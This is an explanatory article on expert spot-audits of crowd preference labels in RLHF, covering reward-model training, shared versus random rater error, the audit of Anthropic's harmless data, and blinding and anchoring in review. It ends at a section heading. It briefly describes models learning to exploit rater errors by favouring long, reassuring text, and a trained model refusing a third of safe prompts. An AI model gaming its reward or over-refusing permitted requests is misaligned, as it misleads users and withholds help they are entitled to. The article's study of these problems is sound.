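# Expert spot-audits of crowd preference labels

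## Preference labels, crowd raters and expert checks

A spot-audit of preference labels is a quality check on the human judgments used to build AI chatbots. Companies that build language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's text, ask people to read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Each record is called a preference label. Most labels come from crowd raters, who are crowd workers, contractors or volunteer users not chosen for their knowledge of the prompt's subject. In a spot-audit, an expert judges a sample of the same comparisons again. The expert is either someone who knows the subject or a researcher who wrote the rating guidelines. Where the two judgments differ, the original label may be wrong. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how much error the full set of labels contains, and of what kind.

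A developer who distrusts one rater's label can ask two more raters and take the majority, which is cheaper than an expert audit. This works well as long as the three raters make mistakes on different comparisons, but it doesn't help when all three are fooled by the same fluent but false answer.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with tablets for high blood pressure, and the model generates two responses. One is long and friendly and ends by assuring the user that ibuprofen is fine for everybody. The other is three sentences long: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can weaken some of the usual tablets, so ask a pharmacist first. A rater with no medical training, working against a timer, finds the long response more helpful and picks it, though a pharmacist would have picked the short one.

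The method for turning such clicks into a chatbot dates from 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that simply continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses at a time for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a quick way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 of them.

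OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater turned down, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. The gap between the two scores also has a plain reading: it is the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer the first response to the second. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1.1 means odds of three to one.

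In the last stage, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that imitates the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, none with a human label. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) noted renewed interest in this approach. With either method, labels on one set of prompts shape the answers to prompts that no rater has read. OpenAI wanted this effect and got it. Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the ibuprofen click can affect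 answers about other drugs in the same way.

### Who rates and who reviews in 2026

For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and picked them for their results on a screening test. The work looks much the same today but involves far more people. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real users' ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think each user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of responses. One of their guides defines an excellent response as accurate and helpful, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Judging accuracy, unlike warmth, takes some knowledge of the subject. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed to Cox's outlet that it uses human review too.

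The most detailed account of daily practice is Varsha Bansal's 2025 Guardian investigation of Google's raters, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Google gets many of its raters from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. One rater described the job as reading a prompt and two responses, choosing the one that better fits the guidelines, and rating it for violations. GlobalLogic divides its raters into generalists and "super raters", who include small groups with specialised knowledge. It started with 25 super raters in 2023 and grew to almost 2,000, before layoffs in 2025 cut the two tiers to a combined total of roughly 1,500. Google says the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", so these labels may be used more to test models than to train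 them.

Pay varies widely. GlobalLogic started generalists at $16 an hour and super raters at $21, according to Bansal's interviewees. The Nation (2025) reported $20 or more for super raters, who do the same kind of work as generalists but usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate. Nieman Lab described a freelancer on the platform Outlier who scores anonymised chats against a rubric, mostly for $17 to $20. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median of $15. Two-thirds of those workers also spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

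Platforms such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists, including lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists, for AI developers at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). They hire by the project, sometimes after an interview with AI software. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. For law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* showed one platform offering $24 and another $300. These advertised rates are weak evidence of what people earn. Still, an hour of a specialist's time plausibly costs three to ten times as much as a generalist's, which largely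 explains why experts check a sample and leave most of the rating to the crowd.

Some projects review the same material several times. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) described Project Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers write realistic work assignments for at least $50 an hour. The labelling company Handshake AI reviews the material twice, once with an industry expert who checks job-specific details, and OpenAI then conducts a third review. The project shows where an expert check can fit into the production process, although it is not an audit of preference labels because the freelancers write tasks rather than compare responses.

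A rater with a higher degree may still lack expertise on a given comparison. A physicist who rates the two ibuprofen responses, for example, is a crowd rater for that comparison. One super rater told Bansal that he gets several questions a day that he is not qualified to handle, and that he had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". In December 2024 Google stopped letting its Gemini contractors skip prompts outside their expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

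### Random error and systematic error

Random error differs from rater to rater. One misreads the prompt, another clicks the wrong button late in a shift. Suppose that each of three raters has a 25% chance of picking the worse response, and that their slips are independent of one another. The majority goes wrong when exactly two of them slip or when all three do:

$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 = 0.141 + 0.016 \approx 0.156$$

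If three raters each err 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 15.6% of the time. The error rate falls to 10.4% with five raters and 4.9% with nine.

Systematic error pushes many raters' labels in the same direction. If all three raters mistakenly prefer the long ibuprofen response because it is long and reassuring, the majority label will be wrong too, and adding a hundred raters with the same habit would not correct it.

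Real sets of labels presumably contain both shared and independent errors. If one comparison in ten fools every rater, and raters err independently 25% of the time on the rest, a majority vote of three raters is wrong on about 24% of all comparisons, and a majority vote of nine on about 14%. Adding more raters can't bring the error below 10%.

Shared mistakes should be most common where raters work under the same conditions, and reports on rating work describe many such conditions. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, and more than half of those who work to an estimated time per task felt that it is often too short to do the task accurately. In the article that Casilli reprinted, one Google rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of around 500 words each fell from 30 minutes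 to 15. A rater with so little time may well judge by features that are quick to spot, such as length and tone. Raters who quietly consult the same chatbot, a practice for which platforms have dismissed contractors, would also share its mistakes. This evidence is circumstantial, because the survey and the interviews recorded what workers said about their conditions and did not measure errors in the labels.

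The two kinds of error affect a reward model very differently. If raters slip at random 25% of the time on a pair, three in four labels favour the better response, and training settles on a score gap of about 1.1 in its favour. That gap is smaller than it would be with perfect raters, but it still favours the right response, and more labels make the estimate more reliable. When every rater picks the worse response, the loss falls as that response's score rises, no labels counteract this, and adding more makes the error worse. The error can also spread beyond that pair, because a reward model scores new text by its resemblance to text that raters liked. It can learn a general rule such as "longer and more reassuring is better", and reinforcement learning will then produce more text that fits the rule.

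Nothing in the procedure marks the rule as a mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues confine their survey to methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective", so there is no independent statement of the goal to check the labels against. They list the possibility that a model learns to exploit errors in human judgment among the hazards that researchers debate. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers.

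Validating a reward model in the usual way, against held-out crowd labels, does not reveal habits that the labellers share. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. This is good evidence that the models had not just memorised individual quirks. However, a model that had learned a habit common to all five groups would score higher on this test as a result.

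### What each check can reveal

Developers often summarise the quality of their labels with an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same label. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates measure consistency, which can rise while the labels get worse. Two raters who each make independent errors on 25% of comparisons will agree on 62.5% of them (both right on 56.25%, both wrong on 6.25%). If one comparison in ten is instead misleading enough to fool every rater, agreement rises to 66.3%, because the raters all give the same wrong label on those comparisons, and each rater's accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%.

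The table sets the spot-audit beside the other checks in common use.

| Check | Procedure | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | The developer mixes comparisons with preset answers into a rater's work | Careless or confused individuals; a shared mistake, if a question happens to test for it | Mistakes of a kind the developer did not foresee; errors in the preset answers |
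| Repeated labelling with majority vote | Several raters label the same comparison | Random error, and the comparisons on which raters split | Any mistake that the raters share |
| Adjudication of disputed items | Someone makes a final decision where labels conflict | Which side of a known dispute was wrong | Mistakes on which nobody disagreed |
| Spot-audit | An expert judges a sample of comparisons again, disputed or not | Random error and mistakes that the crowd shares | Mistakes that the experts share; mistakes too rare to turn up in the sample |

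Gold questions come closest to an audit, because an expert may well have supplied the preset answers. But they only cover problems that someone thought to test. If a developer has never considered drug interactions, there will be no gold question about ibuprofen, and raters who all pass the test can still get a comparison about ibuprofen wrong. Developers also have reason to prefer clear-cut gold questions, so that a wrong answer counts fairly against the rater, but clear-cut comparisons are the least likely to mislead a whole crowd. A spot-audit starts from comparisons that raters have already labelled, so it can find faults that nobody anticipated.

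The outcome of adjudication depends heavily on who decides. At GlobalLogic, a second rater receives the same case, and if the two ratings do not match, the raters hold a "consensus meeting". One worker told Bansal that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told Bansal that the collaborative approach can improve accuracy, but warned that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group. The meeting also removes evidence that the comparison was hard, because the records afterwards show two raters in agreement instead of two conflicting labels. If both raters had preferred the long ibuprofen response from the start, they would not have held a meeting.

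An audit can catch that case, but the developer cannot tell from a single mismatch between expert and crowd which kind of error it is. The pharmacist who overrules one label may have found one tired rater's mistake or a habit of the entire workforce. The developer needs a pattern across overruled labels to tell them apart. If those labels mostly favour the longer response, and length has little to do with quality in the sample, a shared preference for length is the likely cause. Having several crowd labels on each audited comparison helps even more. Three raters who each make independent mistakes 25% of the time will all be wrong together on only 1.6% of comparisons, or about three in a sample of 200. If the pharmacist overrules a unanimous crowd on twenty of the 200, independent mistakes are a very poor explanation.

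That inference assumes the pharmacist is right on the twenty. Experts also make mistakes and disagree with each other. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. In some comparisons, neither response is obviously better.

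## When a preference label counts as wrong

If the crowd picks the long ibuprofen response and a pharmacist picks the short one, the developer will conclude that the crowd's label is probably wrong. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Under the guidelines, one of the two responses is better.
2. Experts recognise the better response more reliably than crowd raters do.
3. The expert chose a different response from the crowd.

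We can say that an expert chose differently from the raters only if both answered the same question. If the raters picked the less harmful of two responses, and the expert then judged whether that response was harmful at all, the raters and the expert can both be right.

How reliable the expert has to be depends on whom the expert overrules. Suppose that one response really is better, that the expert finds it with probability $e$, that the crowd label matches it with probability $c$, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two differ, the probability that the crowd label is the wrong one is

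$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)c}$$

When an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees with a rater who is right 75% of the time, the expert is right in 75% of those disagreements. Against the majority vote of three such raters, the figure falls to 62.5%. An expert who is right only 80% of the time is right in 43% of disagreements with that majority, so the crowd is more likely to be correct.

Averages like these hide the comparisons that matter most to an auditor. When a response misleads nearly every untrained reader, $c$ is close to zero and the expert is almost certainly right. The expert therefore has to be more reliable than the crowd on the kind of comparison in dispute, and a good average doesn't establish that.

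Even a reliable expert can differ from the crowd for reasons other than a rater's mistake.

| Kind of fault | Example | What the expert's different choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Raters prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong about a drug | The label is wrong, if accuracy outweighs tone under the guidelines |
| Departure from the guidelines | Raters prefer five paragraphs where the user asked for two sentences, and the guidelines reward doing as the user asked | The label is wrong by the developer's rules, even if many readers would enjoy the longer text |
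| Difference in taste | Raters prefer one poem and a poet prefers the other | The two groups like different things |
| Fault in the pair itself | Both responses are harmful, or both are nonsense | Very little about the raters, who had no good option |

### Facts and rules

The ibuprofen comparison is close to a best case for an audit, because a pharmacist is trained to judge the disputed point and anyone who doubts the pharmacist can look up the interaction. Even here, the developer needs a rule that a dangerous mistake outweighs a pleasant tone. Under the guide for OpenAI's contractors that Cox described, responses should be both accurate and warm, and the long response is warmer.

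Few people would dispute that a response should rank lower if it gets a drug interaction wrong. The ranking is less obvious when a history essay misdates a minor battle but is otherwise far better than its rival. A historian can judge whether the date is wrong, but whoever wrote the guidelines should decide how heavily the mistake counts.

Labels that depart from the rating guidelines need a different auditor. If a user asks for two sentences and the raters reward five paragraphs, a pharmacist is no better qualified than anyone else to judge the label. The best judge is the researcher who wrote the guideline and knows its purpose. The label is still wrong in the sense that matters to the developer, because the raters' job was to apply the guideline, whether or not it is a good one.

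### Comparisons that the guidelines do not settle

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. One response gives three steps, and the other adds a paragraph on what to try if they fail. The guidelines call for complete and concise answers but don't rank completeness against concision. A network engineer picks the longer response and the crowd picks the shorter. Neither has made a mistake, because the guidelines don't favor either response. An auditor who records a crowd error is in effect applying a rule that the raters never saw.

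Vague words cause the same problem less visibly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so all of them will pass the usual reliability tests. An expert who disagrees with one of them may be using the word differently.

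*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) made a related point before preference labels became common. It links worker quality, the clarity of the item and the ambiguity of the answer options, and a problem with any of the three can show up as disagreement. One task asked workers to choose the relation between drug and disease in a sentence about erythromycin failing to cure syphilis in a pregnant woman. The options included "treats" and "contraindicates", and a careful worker could justify choosing either or both. Scoring that worker against a single expert answer would count a problem with the task's wording as the worker's error.

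Experts may find it hard to write down their standards, though doing so is the obvious remedy (a later section covers rewriting guidelines). In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, first using only information about the expert's background, then adding the expert's written criteria. With the criteria added, the share of scores that the model matched exactly fell for seven experts, rose for one and stayed the same for another. The largest drop was from about 32% to 18%.

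One explanation is that the experts were using standards they couldn't put into words. But they wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, as Lin and colleagues acknowledged. The 8-billion-parameter model may also have made poor use of good criteria. The result is therefore only suggestive, and it concerns business judgment, which depends heavily on guesses about the market. A pharmacist, by contrast, can state the objection to the ibuprofen answer in one sentence. When an auditor can't point to a fact or a line in the guidelines, the developer learns that the expert and the crowd differ, but has little reason to call the crowd wrong.

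### Pairs in which both responses are bad

The best-known audit of crowd preference labels is easy to misread. In 2022 Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset, which other developers have since used to train more than 200 models. For the "harmless" part, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and then pick the more harmful of two responses, which made the other response the preferred one. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to get more varied material.

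Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 400 of these conversations to develop a set of categories. They then drew a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 preferred responses and sorted those 4,200 by hand. They found 11.8% acceptable because the model declined on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, and harmless only because the model had produced gibberish, repeated the question or failed to understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, for example because they answered the dangerous request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups.

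The raters compared two responses, while the auditors judged only the winner, against an absolute standard, so neither 43.7% nor 88.2% can be read as the share of labels the raters got wrong. If one response explains how to break into a car and the other adds advice on threatening the owner, a rater who prefers the first has chosen correctly, but the auditors would still label it harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues described the raters' position as an "illusion of choice" and wrote that they did not challenge the crowd's interpretation of harmlessness.

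Their figures don't show that the raters chose correctly either. A rater who preferred a harmful response to an acceptable one probably did choose badly, and the categories don't show how often this happened. Chehbouni and colleagues wrote that raters picked the harmful responses only because the alternative was worse. This is plausible, but testing it would require judging the rejected responses as well. Chehbouni and colleagues also did the audit themselves, and only one of them judged each conversation, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have chosen another category.

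The audit is much better evidence about the pairs than about the people who rated them. At best, a reward model can learn from a pair of harmful responses that one is less bad. This becomes a problem when a developer treats the winner as a good answer. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in an experiment that followed a common recipe. They trained three older models to imitate the preferred responses, then trained them on the comparisons. After training on the full dataset, a version of the 2019 model GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the "helpful" part alone. It refused 61% of unsafe test prompts, up from almost none, but it also refused 34% of the safe ones.

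The researchers thought the many failed responses among the winners probably caused the apologies. The percentages are weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and go through much more safety training. But a correct label on a bad pair could have the same effect on a newer model if its developer trained it to copy the winning response. An auditor who can only choose between the two responses can't report this problem, but an extra "both bad" option would make that possible.

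### Whether experts or users set the standard

When a label compares two poems, people can disagree about what would make it wrong. Guidelines might ask annotators to choose the better-written poem, but a poet and a casual reader will understand "better-written" differently, so the developer has to decide whose understanding counts.

The case for trusting casual readers' labels is strong. Most people who ask a chatbot for a poem are not poets, and they want something that they or their friends will enjoy. A crowd rater resembles them far more than a poet does. On this view, an expert who overrules the crowd changes the target from what users like to what experts think they should like. A model trained on the corrected labels would write for a small professional audience that may never use it.

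Trained readers and general readers can prefer different literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and writers from leading creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Two groups then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them: 28 readers with the same professional training as the writers, and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers leaned towards the AI. The reported odds ratios imply that trained readers chose the AI excerpt as better written in about 27% of comparisons and general readers in about 57%.

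The general readers chose the human excerpts less than half the time, by a margin far too large to be chance. If the human excerpts were better and these readers were just too careless to notice, their choices should have moved towards 50%, not past it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers a partial explanation from other comparisons of AI and human writing. Readers fell into two main types according to the textual features they rewarded. One type, made up largely of lay readers, applied its own standard, favouring accessible text and rich vocabulary.

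The experts' verdict also reversed when the AI writing changed. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, trained readers preferred the AI excerpt for quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) reported a similar reversal among 28 expert judges, while their 131 lay judges preferred the AI throughout. In interviews afterwards, the expert writers said they had lost confidence in their own taste and were no longer sure what good writing was. These doubts might reasonably make a developer hesitate to use experts' judgments to correct a crowd's labels.

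Still, the same data pose some difficulty for defenders of lay taste, because general readers hardly agreed with one another. On the quality of the prompted AI writing, their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "What users like" was a slight overall preference among people with very different tastes, so one lay reader's label poorly predicted another's.

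The trained readers disliked the prompted AI text partly because of its clichés. A phrase becomes a cliché through repetition, so someone who judges a few excerpts may not mind a phrase that would irritate someone who reads chatbot prose every day. If so, regular users could come to share the trained readers' complaint, but the experiment didn't test this.

The wording of the question also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers which excerpt was closer to the named author's style. Between prompted AI writing and human imitations, general readers had no significant preference, while trained readers clearly favoured the human imitations. When the task is to write like Margaret Atwood, the standard is her style rather than the reader's taste, and people who know her books well are better placed to judge whether a text meets it. An expert could therefore have good grounds to overrule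 the crowd on style but much weaker grounds on quality, for the same two excerpts.

The case for lay preferences is weakest where a fact can be checked. A person who asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure wants to avoid harm. They prefer the long response because they believe it, and would presumably change their choice if they learned it was false. By contrast, someone who enjoys a poem can still enjoy it after being told it is full of clichés. As a rough test, an auditor can ask whether the rater would make the same choice after learning what the expert knows. If not, the correction helps satisfy the rater's own preference, so the argument for giving users what they want supports it.

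The ibuprofen case is only an illustration, and how often lay raters fall for a pleasant medical error has to be measured. At least one rater is on record vouching for a false statement. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a participant praised an answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet. A single example can't establish a rate, but it does show that a rater may call an answer accurate without having checked it.

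Whether a preference label counts as wrong depends largely on what raters were asked to judge. For the "helpful" part of its dataset, Anthropic told raters to consider factual accuracy, so a rater who rewarded a false answer had failed at the task and could not defend the label as a matter of taste. For the "harmless" part, Anthropic left harm undefined and raters used their own judgment, so an expert who disagreed with a label would have had no rule to cite.

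### Raters with no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the crowd often has no preferences to record, though both sides of that dispute assume it does. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. If a label records one, the question of whether it matches what the rater "really" prefers may have no answer.

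Their most striking evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical material clearly different scores, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real attitude. But they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such ratings are.

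The claim most likely to be repeated is that removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It uses data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. According to their appendix, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

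Seventeen prompts out of 150 is 11.3%, and eleven is 7.3%. Together they make 18.7%, so the headline figure may be their sum, although the paper does not explain how it was calculated. By the appendix's numbers, removing the inconsistent raters, who are half the workforce, changes about one verdict in nine. The abstract also reports a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings, but in the body of the paper this is the gap between the two halves of the workforce, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

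Even 11.3% is probably too high for ordinary material. Li and colleagues deliberately filled their set with borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can easily change the verdict. The inconsistency measure is also questionable. It compares the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random groups of that person's scores. A rater who rightly gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 could therefore look inconsistent. And the raters scored single prompts, whereas a preference label compares two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

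A better test in the same paper used three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The percentage is rough because there were only three pairs, but differences that large are hard to explain by a rater's values. Li and colleagues had attributed disagreement in these data mainly to differences in values, and found, for instance, that raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores. Both explanations can be true, since people can differ in their values and still apply them inconsistently.

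In the experiment that produced the Lucifer example, Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as if the participant had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many explained what was good about a response they had just rejected.

This result suggests that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why the rater made a choice, which matters to anyone who settles a disputed label by asking the rater to defend it. It is not an error rate for preference labels, because the page showed only one response from each pair, many pairs may have been close, and some justifications still matched the original choice.

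When a rater has no settled preference, the case for trusting lay taste weakens more than the case for auditing facts. If a rater has no real view of two poems, the label is weak evidence of what users enjoy, and a poet who disagrees has no error to correct. But if a rater with no view about ibuprofen picks the dangerous answer, the label is wrong, however casually the rater chose it.

Developers can look for unsettled preferences without hiring an expert. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. This identifies raters who often change their answers, but it won't catch a rater who picks the reassuring ibuprofen answer both times.

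## Choosing which labels the experts review

A pharmacist can catch the wrong ibuprofen label only by reviewing that comparison. If there is time to review only 200 of 10,000 labels, the developer has to decide whether to use the review to find wrong labels or to measure how common they are, because the best sample for the first purpose is a poor one for the second.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

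In a simple random sample, every label has the same chance of selection. If the pharmacist overrules 26 of 200 labels drawn this way, the developer can estimate that about 13% of all 10,000 are wrong, give or take five percentage points. A random sample can also turn up a kind of mistake that nobody suspected, because the selection doesn't depend on where anyone expects to find mistakes. But it covers rare material badly. If one comparison in a hundred is about drug interactions, the pharmacist will see only about two of them in a sample of 200.

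With a stratified sample, the developer sorts the labels into groups and draws at random within each group. The pharmacist might get 50 comparisons about drug interactions and 150 about everything else, which is enough for a rough comparison of the two. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used this design to check language models' preference labels for grammar corrections. Four people judged 50 pairs on which three model votes had been unanimous and 50 on which the votes had split. They reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones, so split votes probably mark harder comparisons. The average, 50%, doesn't describe the whole dataset, because the researchers chose to draw half of their sample from the split votes.

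A targeted sample consists of labels that already look suspicious, for example because the rater failed several gold questions or a model predicts a different choice. Experts usually find more errors per hour this way, and the developer can study each one. But the error rate applies only to the suspicious labels, and the sample leaves out any mistake that didn't arouse suspicion.

### Running the audit step by step

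The developer starts by writing down a specific question, such as "For what share of these 10,000 health comparisons would a pharmacist, following the guidelines the raters had, prefer the response the rater rejected?" Unlike "How good are our labels?", which is too vague, this question specifies which labels the audit covers, who judges them and by what rules. A pharmacist working from newer guidelines would mark some labels as errors even though they followed the guidelines in force when the raters made them.

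Next, a random number generator picks the labels, and the developer records each label's probability of being picked. The pharmacist must not swap an awkward comparison for an easier one. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) studied ways of combining a few trusted labels with many predictions. When the chance that a trusted label is missing depends on what the label would have been, all the methods give biased estimates, even those that use only the trusted labels. If the pharmacist skips the hardest comparisons, and those are also the ones that fooled the crowd, the audit will report too few errors.

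The pharmacist then judges each comparison blind. The screen shows the prompt and the two responses in shuffled order, without the crowd's label, the rater's name or any sign that a label looked suspicious. The order is shuffled because an expert might notice if the crowd's favourite always came first. The name is hidden because reviewers who go through one person's work at a time soon form an opinion of its quality, according to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), and may then miss mistakes or judge acceptable work too harshly. This is practical advice from image labelling rather than a measured effect, but hiding a name takes almost no effort.

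The expert also needs to be able to mark a tie. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that building a preference dataset repeatedly turned up pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that even trained annotators struggled to say which response was better. An expert forced to choose may contradict the crowd on about half of such pairs, and the audit will count those contradictions as errors. A separate option for pairs in which both responses are bad lets the expert report the problem that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's data.

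Finally, the expert writes a short reason for each choice, ideally citing a fact or a line in the guidelines. The expert should do this before seeing the crowd's label, since the participants in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had never made. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, when they audited a test of whether software can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Three lexicographers independently reviewed items that a panel of models had flagged, and agreement between two of the three settled each result. The audit changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. The researchers released every reviewer's choice and reasoning, so readers can check the corrections.

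### How a visible label pulls an expert

Showing the pharmacist the crowd's label and asking whether it is right, though perhaps quicker, risks anchoring, the tendency to judge close to a value one has just seen.

Some of the best evidence on experts comes from breast screening in England, where two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible, which is about one-seventh lower. If experts in a spot-audit also disagreed less when they could see the crowd's labels, the developer would conclude that the labels were better than they are.

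Most screening centres used one arrangement throughout, so part of the gap may come from differences between centres. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded, which the blinding is unlikely to have caused.

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested the effect by showing 15 radiologists a random number and telling them it was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologists scored 0.71 without the number and 0.48 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An audit would probably produce a much weaker effect. The radiologists had to enter an estimate before they saw the mammogram, which may have committed them to the number, and in some trials they saw the image for only a fifth of a second.

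Anchoring can make the final labels worse as well as more alike. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students corrected grammatical analyses of sentences, some produced by a person and others by software. One program's output matched the corrected version 82% of the time when the students started from a person's analysis, and 89% when they started from the program's. Where the two corrected versions differed, judges who didn't know where each came from preferred the one based on a person's analysis 57% to 64% of the time.

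Crowd workers can move much further toward a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked workers to tag the themes in recorded conversations. The majority's tags overlapped with a language model's suggestions by 40% when workers couldn't see the suggestions and by 81% to 87% when they could. The researchers left open whether experts would resist better. Workers also took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per item compared with 54 without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

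If experts have to see the existing label, the developer can at least require an explicit action to approve it. Reviewers for *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) had to either delete a mark to approve each annotation or type a correction, so they couldn't approve one by scrolling past it.

### Flagging suspicious labels with a reward model

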